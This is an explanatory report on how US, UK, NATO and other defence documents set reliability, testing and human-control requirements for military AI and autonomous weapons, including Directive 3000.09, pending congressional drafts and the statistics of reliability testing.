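# How military doctrine describes the reliability and control of AI systems

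## Which documents count as military doctrine, and what they bind

Military doctrine, in the strict sense, is the guidance that an armed force approves and teaches on how to fight, such as how to plan a campaign or divide work between aircraft and ground troops. Many writers use the word more loosely, for almost anything a defence ministry publishes about how it means to operate. Such documents now regularly cover AI systems, which armed forces use to recognise vehicles in drone footage, propose targets, plan supply runs and, in some weapons, choose what to strike. Defence ministries have therefore written down how dependable these systems must be and who must be able to direct or stop them.

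States describe how people should control military AI systems in documents that differ widely in how binding they are. Officials must follow a minister's order that people be able to switch a system off, but the same requirement in a diplomat's conference paper is a negotiating position, which the state may drop the following year.

### Orders that staff must follow

The US Defense Department (the Pentagon) has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, so recent papers carry "DoW" where older ones carry "DoD". Its *DoW Issuances Program* (2026) sets out what each type of internal rule is for and who may approve it. Four types matter here.

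| Type | Purpose | Who normally approves it | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Top-level policy, authority and responsibilities | The Secretary or Deputy Secretary | 12 pages, no procedures (charters may run longer) |
| Instruction | Policy and general procedures within one field | The senior official in charge of that field | Separate volumes beyond 50 pages |
| Manual | Detailed procedures for carrying out a directive or instruction | The same official, a principal deputy or certain other Senate-confirmed officials | Separate volumes beyond 100 pages |
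| Directive-type memorandum | Urgent matters that cannot wait for one of the above | Depends on the content, up to the Secretary | 20 pages; two years, unless extended |

DoD Directive 3000.09, the US rule for autonomous weapons, belongs to the top row. Rules of this kind bind only the department's own parts, such as the military services and the combatant commands that run operations. The department publishes its rules for the public and other agencies in the Code of Federal Regulations. A company that sells the Air Force an AI system generally has to meet a directive's requirements only if its contract repeats them.

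The Department of War allows 160 working days to issue or reissue a directive or instruction once it is drafted, or 192 with an optional extra legal review, so these rules are fairly stable on paper. The Secretary can set policy more quickly through a policy memorandum, which falls outside this process. The department does not make these memoranda available to the public on its website, and releasing one requires separate approval. Someone who reads only the published directive therefore cannot be certain that a memorandum hasn't since changed how the department applies it.

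Britain's closest counterpart on AI is Joint Service Publication 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). Part 1 is a directive to all ministry staff, in which "must" marks a requirement and "should" marks recommended good practice. The ministry accepts that some AI applications cannot meet every requirement, and their teams then have to assess and manage the additional risk. The cover note calls the publication "the aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools are still in development. A British project can therefore miss a "must" requirement for a time and still follow the policy, provided that its managers understand the risk and have a plan to comply.

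### Doctrine in the strict sense

Doctrine proper leaves more to the commander. Since January 2019, the home page of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electronic Library*, the collection of doctrine shared by all the US services, has described joint doctrine as "official advice" and the commander's judgment as "paramount in all situations". The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Defence Doctrine* similarly states that it is authoritative but that readers need judgement to apply it. A commander who departs from doctrine may well have to explain why, but the departure alone does not amount to disobeying an order.

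Each NATO member decides how to adopt the alliance's doctrine. According to the British edition of NATO's *AJP-01*, the ministry can adopt an allied publication as national doctrine without altering its text, and add its own boxes, which take precedence where terms or processes differ. Members can also accept a publication with formal reservations. In NATO's *AJP-3.2*, on land operations, Germany objected to the way the text uses "end state" and recorded the narrower meaning under which it would apply the document. This suggests some caution about any shared NATO phrase on AI, since two allies may have accepted it while understanding it differently.

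The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Note 25-1 Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), which the service's doctrine centre dates to 8 April 2025, is an American example of AI doctrine in the strict sense. According to the Air Force's accompanying announcement, *New artificial intelligence doctrine guides future warfighting*, the note is meant to give airmen a basic understanding of what AI can do, its limits and what to consider before using it. The examples range from Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed aircraft meant to fly alongside piloted ones, to software that predicts when a part will need maintenance.

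The announcement names three difficulties with AI: biased data, cybersecurity, and a shortage of people who know AI well enough to use it sensibly. A model trained on unrepresentative examples will make systematic errors when conditions differ, and an AI system gives attackers one more thing to tamper with. An appendix helps airmen decide whether to use an AI tool in their mission area and, if so, how.

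The U.S. Air Force describes the note as a "doctrinal bridge" between current policy and emerging operational needs. The note encourages airmen to use AI in line with the Pentagon's policies, and an airman would have to look in those policies for what is compulsory.

### Strategies, safety standards and papers for the United Nations

A strategy sets goals and priorities, and it usually takes effect through later orders. Britain's Ministry of Defence, for example, published a Defence AI Strategy in 2022 with a policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, which set out five ethical principles. Joint Service Publication 936 followed in 2024 to turn those principles into duties for particular people. NATO's 2021 principles of responsible use are also commitments that each ally has to carry out through its own rules.

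Technical safety standards are for engineers and suppliers. The UK Ministry of Defence refers its AI projects to Defence Standard 00-055, which covers the safety of software and other programmable parts, and Defence Standard 00-056, which covers safety management for the whole system that contains the software. The ministry acknowledges that, within AI, 00-055 currently covers only machine learning, so engineers may have to work out additional checks for other kinds, such as expert systems that apply hand-written rules.

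The papers that states submit to the United Nations do not bind any state, even the one that wrote them. Most of the papers on autonomous weapons were submitted to talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. The talks began informally in 2014 and moved to a formal group of government experts in 2017. The papers are still useful for interpretation. For example, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, relies on an American white paper of August 2018 to explain a key word in Directive 3000.09. The same briefing records a US-led political declaration of November 2023 on the responsible military use of AI, a non-binding statement of intent that 58 states had endorsed a year later.

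The talks proceed by consensus, so a single government can hold them up. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report of the convention's review conference in November 2026. The states instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose legal status is unsettled. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. Almost all detailed requirements for military AI are therefore still national.

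### An uneven public record

The United States publishes the most, though its public record is incomplete. For a classified directive or instruction, the public can see little beyond the number, date, unclassified title and responsible office. Viewing the full list of joint doctrine publications requires a military access card. Britain has released Part 1 of its AI directive without its references to internal policies, which the defence ministry says does not materially affect the content. Part 2, which explains how to comply, is not available to the general public, according to *Supporting Resources*, on the website for an AI ethics tool developed with the ministry's research laboratory. NATO publishes its AI principles and a good deal of general doctrine.

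Outsiders can read little of China's operational doctrine, so they rely on government white papers, position papers for diplomatic meetings, and articles in army newspapers such as PLA Daily. Russia has stated its views on military AI mainly in papers for the UN talks. Its "Military Doctrine", most recently published in 2014, is a state paper on threats and on when Russia would use force, closer to what Western governments call a strategy. Israel publishes little, and much of what outsiders know comes from the army's replies to journalists.

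This makes comparing countries risky. If Israel or China has published no testing requirement, it may have none, or it may have one that is secret. The countries that publish the most are also the most open to criticism, because outsiders can find the loopholes in British or American rules but can only guess at those elsewhere.

Who wrote a text, and in what capacity, also matters. A signed order is good evidence of what a force requires of its members but weak evidence of what they actually do, which has to be established from audits, test results or accounts from users. An official's statement shows the position a government wants others to hear, and the official can revise it without changing any rule. An officer's article in a service journal shows that people in the force are discussing an idea, which may never become policy. The value of a press report on an unpublished text depends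 on the reporter's access, because outsiders cannot compare the quoted lines with the surrounding text or tell whether it was final or a draft.

A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, mixes material of different standing. It quotes publicly available American and British rules. It also quotes the Israeli army's account of Lavender, a system used in selecting targets in Gaza, alongside press reports that the army disputes. The author's own suggestions, such as a drill in which an operator reads out the model's confidence score before a commander approves a strike, have no official standing. The article is useful as a sign of what worries officers, but its facts need checking. For example, it lists Gospel and Habsora as two Israeli systems, although Habsora is the Hebrew name for Gospel.

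### Terms that recur in the documents

Verification demonstrates that a system meets its requirements, and validation demonstrates that it meets the user's needs. The UK Ministry of Defence phrases these two checks, together called V&V, as "did we build it right" and "did we build the right thing". Suppose a ministry orders software that must recognise tanks in 95 percent of a set of daylight photographs. Software that does this passes verification, but it fails validation if the crews who receive it fight mostly at night.

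Test and evaluation (T&E) means running trials and judging the results, and it supplies much of the evidence for V&V. Developers usually test the system against its specification first. Users then try it under conditions close to real operations, a step American documents call operational testing. For the weapons that Directive 3000.09 covers, the Pentagon wants trials in realistic surroundings against opponents who adapt. According to the Congressional Research Service, if the way such a weapon operates changes, for instance through machine learning, it needs further testing.

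The phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe where a person stands in the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing. The Congressional Research Service matches them to the American categories:

- *In the loop*: a semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only the targets or target groups that an operator has selected.
- *On the loop*: a weapon that selects and engages targets itself, while an operator watches and can halt it.
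- *Out of the loop*: a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention by an operator.

The "in the loop" category includes "fire and forget" missiles, which home in by themselves on a target that a person has chosen. The phrase therefore means that a person picked the target, but not necessarily that anyone can call off the attack after launch.

Decision-support systems, which propose targets, plans or assessments for a person to decide on, fit these categories poorly. Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons, so it does not apply to a program that only recommends targets. The British directive covers such tools, including software that develops courses of action or plans logistics. A person is formally in charge, but how much that person contributes depends on the time and information available. In the scenario in The Cove, a commander has ninety seconds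 to approve a strike recommended by an allied country's model, and the legal adviser gets thirty of those seconds.

Legal review is separate from testing. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. It binds only parties to the protocol, which include Britain, Australia, China and Russia. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and Israel has not signed. The Pentagon still reviews the legality of its weapons under its own rules. Article 36 lets each state choose its method of review and does not require any state to publish the outcome.

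It is unsettled whether the legal review requirement covers decision-support systems. Software that only advises is arguably not a weapon, since a person makes the decision and another device does the harm. But "means or method of warfare" is broader than "weapon", and a program that shapes which people an army attacks is arguably part of its method. Updates also make review harder. A missile stays much the same after its review, but a supplier may retrain or replace a model many times while it is in service, and each new version may propose different targets. The Cove cites work by the researchers Klaudia Klonowska and Damian Copeland on these questions, and proposes that Australia publish a rule on when a changed model needs another legal review.

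## Human judgment over the use of force: the US rule for autonomous weapons

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update DoD Directive 3000.09, its rule for autonomous weapons, within 90 days. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is mainly meant to speed up the use of AI in national security, and it also calls for a yearly review of the directive. The deadline was 3 September, but no new text had appeared publicly by early December, so the January 2023 version appears to remain in force.

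The delay may simply reflect the Pentagon's ordinary timetable for a directive, which allows 160 working days after drafting. Ninety days contain just over 60. At the ordinary pace, even a text drafted on the day of the order would not come out until late January 2027. The Pentagon may also have changed the rule without publishing the change. According to the Congressional Research Service, a provision of the defence act for fiscal 2024 requires the Secretary to notify the defence committees of Congress of any change within 30 days and explain it, but that notice does not go to the public.

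### Which weapons the directive covers

Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed *DoD Directive 3000.09* in November 2012. The current version, *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, replaced it on 25 January 2023. Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the Pentagon had deleted the word "human" before "operator" in the definition of an autonomous weapon. The deletion changes little because the new glossary defines an operator as a person.

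The directive applies to armed systems at every stage from design to use, whether or not the force they apply is lethal. It excludes mines, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions and munitions that a person steers by hand, for instance by holding a laser on the target. It also excludes cyber capabilities, so an AI agent that breaks into enemy networks by itself needs no approval under the directive.

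### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US rule requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon has not defined the phrase further. An August 2018 US white paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. The vagueness is deliberate, according to a 2016 US statement at the United Nations cited in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026).

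The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is flexible for a sensible reason. A ship's crew may have seconds to respond to an incoming missile, while the planners of a strike on a bridge may have days. A rule that required the same human involvement in both cases would either leave the ship defenceless or require too little of the planners. But the phrase also gives outsiders almost nothing to check. It is hard to think of a weapon that would plainly fail this requirement without also breaking one of the directive's more specific rules.

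The directive's 2023 text does not use the phrase "human in the loop", though news reports often describe the directive as requiring one. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the phrase appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy. The Congressional Research Service explains that "human judgment" means involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require anyone to control it manually.

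Suppose a commander sends a munition to search a stretch of sea for one hour and attack any warship of a certain class. The commander has chosen the place, time and type of target, perhaps after checking that no civilian ships are nearby, but nobody approves the particular ship that the munition hits. This could well satisfy the requirement for human judgment even though no human is in the loop.

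Pentagon officials themselves blur the difference. In June 2026, one told NOTUS for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive contains no such rule. If it did, the Pentagon would hardly need a special procedure for approving weapons that choose their own targets. The official may have meant only that a person always activates the weapon and is responsible for it, which is a much weaker assurance than most readers would infer.

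### Testing, limits and controls

The Pentagon expects testing, together with training and doctrine, to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will:

- function as anticipated in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures;
- complete its engagements within a period, an area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intend;
- be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

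The directive attaches no number to "sufficient". It explains "minimise" in a looser sense than usual, as keeping the risk of unintended engagements at "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". This is reasonable for a weapon, since the risk would be lowest if it never fired, but the directive leaves the people who develop, test and approve each system to decide what level is acceptable.

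An "unintended engagement" is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. It includes civilian damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The definition therefore depends mainly on what the commander intended. If a commander sends a weapon against a building, mistakenly believing it is a barracks, and the weapon hits that building precisely, the strike is probably not an unintended engagement. Preventing that kind of mistake falls to intelligence work and the law of war.

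Under the second of the three requirements, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within its limits must terminate it or get further input from the operator before continuing. For example, a munition might have half an hour to find a radar inside a ten-kilometre square. If it has found nothing when the time is up, it may signal the operator for another ten minutes. If the enemy is jamming its radio, it cannot reach the operator and must stop. The Pentagon lets designers decide whether the munition then flies home, disarms itself or crashes somewhere harmless.

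The rules for controls are more concrete. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, for example by clearly showing which actions they must perform and which the system will perform. It must also give them transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for turning functions on and off. Designers must protect the weapon against tampering and cyberattack, and use technology and data that the relevant staff can audit and explain. These requirements do not include a general right to recall the weapon.

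Where a weapon contains AI, it must also be consistent with the five DoD AI Ethical Principles, which the Secretary of Defense adopted on 21 February 2020 and which the Department of Defense repeats in the directive:

- *Responsible*: staff exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI.
- *Equitable*: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
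- *Traceable*: the relevant staff understand the technology, and its methods, data sources and documentation are open to audit.
- *Reliable*: each AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life.
- *Governable*: AI capabilities can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people or systems can disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour.

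The last principle fits some weapons badly. An operator can deactivate a drone that is still in contact, but a munition out of radio range can rely only on built-in safeguards, such as a timer or a boundary, and a timer does not react to unintended behaviour. The principles were also fairly abstract when the Pentagon wrote them into the directive. It told its research chief and its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer to work out "concrete, testable requirements" for them, which suggests that engineers did not yet have a full set in 2023.

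### Two approvals, four exemptions and a waiver

Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must all approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must all approve it before fielding. For a large programme, formal development starts at what the Pentagon calls Milestone B, so earlier research needs no senior approval. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use. This includes sending a prototype to a unit for use in operations, but not tests or exercises.

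| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design gives commanders and operators what they need to exercise it | Demonstrations with the actual controls, training and procedures show that they can |
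| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Protections are in place, as is monitoring for changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Legal review | Preliminary | Complete |

Before development, the reviewers also check that the way the weapon selects and attacks targets accounts for risks to other people and objects nearby. A working group with lawyers, testers and AI specialists supports them. An approved weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. The Pentagon sets no threshold for how much change that takes, which matters most for machine learning, where each update may look minor on its own.

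Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior approvals:

1. semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously;
2. supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or vehicles with people on board against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only materiel (equipment) as targets;
3. supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against materiel;
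4. autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, such as a device that stalls engines with radio waves.

"Supervised" here means that an operator can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, even when the weapon has failed. The exemptions waive only the senior review, so an exempt weapon must still allow appropriate human judgment and pass its tests and legal review. Its developers must also document why it is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding.

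In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials in the table can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. The waiver clause does not cover the rules on human judgment, testing and the law of war. But the review is how people outside the programme confirm that the developers have followed those rules, so when it is waived, the department relies more heavily on the assurances of the weapon's own service.

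### Hard cases

A homing missile that an operator has locked onto a particular tank is clearly semi-autonomous. A missile that locks on only after launch is harder to classify because its seeker finds the target in flight. The Department of Defense counts it as semi-autonomous if procedures maximize the chance that the seeker will detect only the selected target when it switches on. The category therefore depends partly on how a crew uses the missile. The same missile would be working as an autonomous weapon if the crew fired it into an area where enemy ships might be and let it attack whichever one its seeker found.

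A ship's automatic defence against missiles is an autonomous weapon because it selects and shoots at targets by itself. The second exemption applies because a crew supervises it, its targets are equipment, and an attack may leave only seconds to respond. On a ship without a crew, the third exemption would apply.

If the navy intended the same guns to select and fire at people, such as swimmers approaching the hull, neither exemption would apply and the weapon would need both senior approvals. A captain could not get around this by changing the settings in an emergency, because combatant commanders must ensure that nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon outside its exemption without approval. If a sailor picks out each swimmer before the gun fires, the gun is working semi-autonomously and does not need the senior approvals. The directive does not settle whether firing at a small attack boat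 with people aboard goes beyond targeting "materiel", since the boat is equipment but shooting at it means shooting at its crew.

A loitering munition circles over an area until it has a target to strike. A munition that picks the target itself is autonomous, and an autonomous attack weapon needs both approvals. It needs them even if an operator watches on a screen and can abort the attack, because the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defence. It also needs them if it is programmed in advance to attack only one model of tank. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but the Pentagon states that a type of target is not a specific group. Just Security describes the Israeli Harpy, which has hunted radar emitters since the early 1990s, as arguably autonomous under the American definition.

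*Just Security* also gives an example in which selecting a specific group does not settle which targets the drones may attack. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. The directive does not specify whether drones that then hunt for single tanks nearby are still attacking the group that the commander selected. Arguably they are, provided that they can recognise the same vehicles. But a drone that can only recognise that something is a tank cannot distinguish the original tanks from others, so it is choosing targets by type.

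Under the US rule, whether a drone that loses its radio link during an attack counts as an autonomous weapon depends on whether a person selected the target it goes on to attack. If the operator had selected the target and the drone only finishes its dive, it is semi-autonomous. According to *Just Security*, Ukraine's drones worked roughly like this in Operation Spiderweb, a strike on Russian airfields in June 2025. Operators selected the final targets, and software could complete the attack if the signal failed. If the target has gone and the drone looks for another, it is an autonomous weapon, and a military service that intended it to do this should have sought approval.

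Jamming is a worse problem for supervised weapons. The Pentagon lists lost communications and jamming among the causes of failure, and it defines a supervised weapon as one in which operators can intervene even during a failure. On a strict reading, a defensive gun is not a supervised weapon, and so would not be exempt, if its only abort command travels over a radio link that an enemy can jam. A programme manager would probably reply that the gun can cease fire automatically when the link drops. That would limit the damage, but it would also let an enemy stop the gun by jamming the link.

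### Can a label keep a weapon out of review?

Some weapons can operate autonomously but are fielded as semi-autonomous. Just Security cites the American company Anduril's Altius drones, which can find and track targets, coordinate with one another and, according to the company, carry out a whole mission. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether to attack. Critics of the directive can object that such a weapon skips the senior review because of a promise about how it will be used, even though it already has everything it needs to attack unaided.

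The directive's text partly supports the objection. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that "is intended to" engage only what an operator has selected, so the category depends on intention rather than capability. The service that wants the weapon is also the first to judge its own intention. The working group advises on whether a weapon needs review when a service or agency asks, but the directive does not require anyone to ask.

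Labeling a weapon semi-autonomous does not always exempt it from the review. A weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes needs the review if it is intended to operate in the autonomous mode, even if units rarely use that mode. A semi-autonomous weapon modified to work autonomously also needs the review, unless another exemption applies. A commander who turned on a dormant autonomous function without the review would be breaking an order.

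The remaining gap is in timing, because the Pentagon can buy thousands of such drones, train crews and write plans around them before any senior official has examined how they choose targets. Testers may not have examined this either, since they would concentrate on the mode the service means to use. When a war or jamming at the front then makes the service want the dormant function, the review comes late and under pressure, and officials can waive it. The Pentagon could close much of this gap by asking the working group to examine any weapon that needs only a software change to become autonomous.

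Outsiders would struggle to tell if a force had used a weapon without the required human judgment, because a drone's debris rarely shows whether a person or the software chose the target. A 2021 United Nations report described possible autonomous attacks in Libya by the Turkish Kargu-2 drone on retreating fighters and supply convoys. The manufacturer, STM, rejects that account and says a human operator carries out the drone's strikes.

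### What Congress and the public can see

Nobody outside the government knows how many weapons have gone through senior review, or whether any has failed. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Just Security infers from the directive that the US military does not currently authorise offensive fully autonomous weapons, though it notes that the Pentagon has never said so directly. This inference seems too strong, because the directive describes how such weapons can be approved. Without a list of approved weapons, the text is consistent with there being none or several.

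The defence act for fiscal 2025 requires a yearly report to the congressional defence committees, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The next year's act added a duty to report waivers under Directive 3000.09. According to the text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, within 30 days of issuing a waiver the Secretary must give the committees the reason, a description of the weapon or technology and the expected duration. The notice must be unclassified but can include a classified annex. The duty also covers any directive that succeeds 3000.09, so the Pentagon cannot avoid it by renumbering the directive. Congress cannot use it to stop a waiver, and a weapon may have been in combat for weeks before the committees learn of the waiver.

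The presidential order of June 2026 worried some members of Congress. In a letter of 12 June, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, put six questions to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and asked for answers by 26 June. The senator wanted to know:

- how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons, or targets recommended by AI, from causing friendly fire;
- whether the Pentagon had assessed if adversaries might use such incidents to cost the United States its bases and overflight rights in allied countries;
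- how it was balancing speed against the risk that an enemy would manipulate the weapons;
- what protects civilians in host countries;
- whether allies receive briefings on autonomous weapons in their territory;
- which staff work on preventing civilian harm.

The second question concerns a risk that ordinary testing could easily miss. An enemy who tricks an American drone into hitting a village in an allied country gains more from the resulting political dispute than from the loss of the drone. Senator Gallego had received no reply by the time of a *NOTUS* interview the following week. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, was less worried about the update and told *NOTUS* that the armed forces have their own reasons to want reliable weapons. Horowitz did see a case for Congress to legislate the human role in decisions to use force.

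The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the defence act for fiscal 2027, finished on 10 June, would write the senior review and the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into statute, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A Deputy Secretary could then no longer change these requirements by rewriting a directive, because only Congress can amend a law. The draft would also prohibit the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The committee does not oppose these weapons, however, and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

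The draft lists features that a weapon must have, but does not define appropriate judgment. Operators must be able to supervise the weapon and to intervene or end its operation, a fail-safe must enable manual control, and the system must record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. Read literally, the manual control requirement goes well beyond the present directive. A loitering munition that works without a radio link could hardly meet it, and the ability to operate without one is a main reason to build autonomous weapons. Much would depend on how the Pentagon interpreted the clause.

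Most of this language comes from a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Parts come from the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. That bill would require the Pentagon's operational testing office to publish its standards for testing AI in autonomous weapons, with benchmarks for reliability and robustness.

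The House Armed Services Committee approved its own draft on 4 June, as Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) reported. One provision covers software that the directive now leaves out. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, it would require the Pentagon to write guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or "materially" influences decisions about the use of force, including the choice of targets and weapons. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". The provision would also address a weakness in the directive's categories. If software proposes a hundred targets and an officer approves them in a few minutes, each missile still counts as semi-autonomous because a person selected its target.

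Neither draft had become law by early December 2026, as far as the public record shows. A Senate Appropriations Committee summary that was online in mid-November still cited the defence act by its bill number, S. 4784. The House and Senate have to agree on one text, and they could remove either provision in the process.

The Pentagon is also reorganising the forces that will use these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November that calls for a new command for drones and other uncrewed systems to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities", and the memo mentions powers to acquire equipment. The 2023 directive requires the military services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies to submit weapons for senior review, so the updated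 text will probably have to add the new command.

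## Reliability: what it means and how much testing shows it

The Pentagon attaches no number to the "sufficient confidence" it wants in autonomous weapons. In the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, it told its research chief to establish "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability," so there may have been none at the time. Once someone chooses a reliability threshold, simple arithmetic gives the minimum testing needed to support it.

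### Reliable but not robust

In the presidential memorandum of June 2026, the White House defines reliability as the ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including those outside the intended operating conditions. National security agencies must assure both in all the AI they adopt, not only in weapons.

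A system can be reliable without being robust, or the reverse. Suppose the army requires software that finds 95 percent of trucks in daylight over desert. A program that finds 98 percent of trucks in those conditions but only 30 percent in snow is reliable but not robust. A program that finds 70 percent of trucks everywhere is fairly robust, but it is unreliable because it never meets the requirement.

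Reliability therefore depends on what the buyer asks for. An agency can make almost any system "reliable" by lowering the requirement or narrowing the conditions. This is legitimate if commanders then keep the system within those conditions, but in war the weather and the enemy can change them. The definition of robustness is also open-ended because it does not specify the level of performance or the amount of variety required. The memorandum ordered the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard test methods for review by 3 October 2026, but it does not require them to publish the result.

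### Why the use has to be defined

The Pentagon's principle that each AI capability must have "explicit, well-defined uses" suits a missile seeker well, because its designers can list the targets, ranges, altitudes and weather it has to handle. Testers can sample from that list, and each trial shows whether the seeker ends up on the right target.

The principle suits a general-purpose model much less well. In one morning a staff officer might use the same language model to translate an intercepted message, shorten an intelligence report and compare supply routes. Good results on one of these jobs are weak evidence of reliability on the others, and for some jobs it is hard to define a failure. Breaking Defense (2025) reported on an American exercise, DASH-2, in which AI tools produced ten strike plans in about eight seconds while human staff produced three in 16 minutes, but not all of the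 AI's plans would have worked. Experts would have to judge every plan to calculate a reliability figure, and they might disagree.

An armed force can still apply the principle by approving a general-purpose model for one job at a time. Testers can examine a use such as "summarise English maintenance reports of up to ten pages". In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, an Air Force official named Cropsey says narrow uses also help operators catch mistakes, because they still have a fairly good idea of what the results should look like. These limits are hard to enforce, because a chat window approved for maintenance reports will usually accept a question about targets too.

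### How many successes in a row

If a weapon works with probability R each time, the chance that it works n times in a row is Rⁿ. When R is 0.9, the chance of 29 straight successes is about 4.7 percent. Testers who see 29 straight successes can therefore conclude with 95 percent confidence that the weapon works more than 90 percent of the time.

In general, testers who want confidence C need Rⁿ to be no larger than 1 − C. Taking logarithms gives the number of failure-free trials:

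n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

| Reliability to demonstrate | Failure-free trials at 95% confidence | Average failures in 1,000 uses at that reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 100 |
| 99% | 299 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 1 |

Demonstrating a failure rate one-tenth as high takes about ten times as many trials. The 95 percent confidence level means that a weapon less than 99 percent reliable would pass all 299 trials less than one time in 20. It does not mean that a weapon that passes has a 95 percent chance of being at least 99 percent reliable.

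A test that allows no failures can also reject decent systems. A weapon that works 95 percent of the time has only a 23 percent chance of completing 29 trials without a failure. Testers can allow one failure, but then need 46 trials to support the same claim of 90 percent reliability, or 473 to support a claim of 99 percent.

The formula does not determine what reliability to require. In a study of AI testing for the US Air Force, the National Academies concluded that how much testing is enough depends as much on users as on developers and testers, and that users will compare a system's performance with what they had before AI. That seems right, though users can make this comparison only if someone has measured how well the old way of working performed.

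### What the arithmetic assumes

The numbers in the table hold only if:

- the system stays the same throughout;
- the result of one trial does not affect or predict the next;
- the trials are a fair sample of the conditions in which troops will use the system.

Tests of image recognition can easily violate the second condition. Three hundred frames from a video of one truck are closer to one trial than to 300, because whatever causes an error in one frame will probably cause one in the next.

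An enemy who adapts breaks the third assumption. Suppose a certain camouflage pattern always fools the software, one vehicle in 500 carries it, and the software makes no other errors. The software is then 99.8 percent reliable, and testers have a 55 percent chance of completing 299 trials without meeting the pattern. If the enemy notices that these vehicles survive and paints the pattern on all of them, reliability falls to zero even though the software has not changed.

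Testers can find such a weakness more efficiently by searching for it deliberately, as an enemy would, than by running more trials on the same mix of vehicles. But a deliberate search is not a random sample, so its results cannot go into the formula. A force that follows the Pentagon's demand for tests against adaptive adversaries will therefore have a percentage for ordinary conditions and a list of known weaknesses, with no accepted way to combine them into one number.

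Frequent updates violate the first condition. The Pentagon wants to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of their release. Suppose a supplier replaces a model every 30 days and testers start counting again each time. They could demonstrate 90 percent reliability on day 29 with one trial a day, 99 percent on day 30 with ten, and 99.9 percent on day 30 with a hundred, so in each case they would finish just as the model was due to be replaced.

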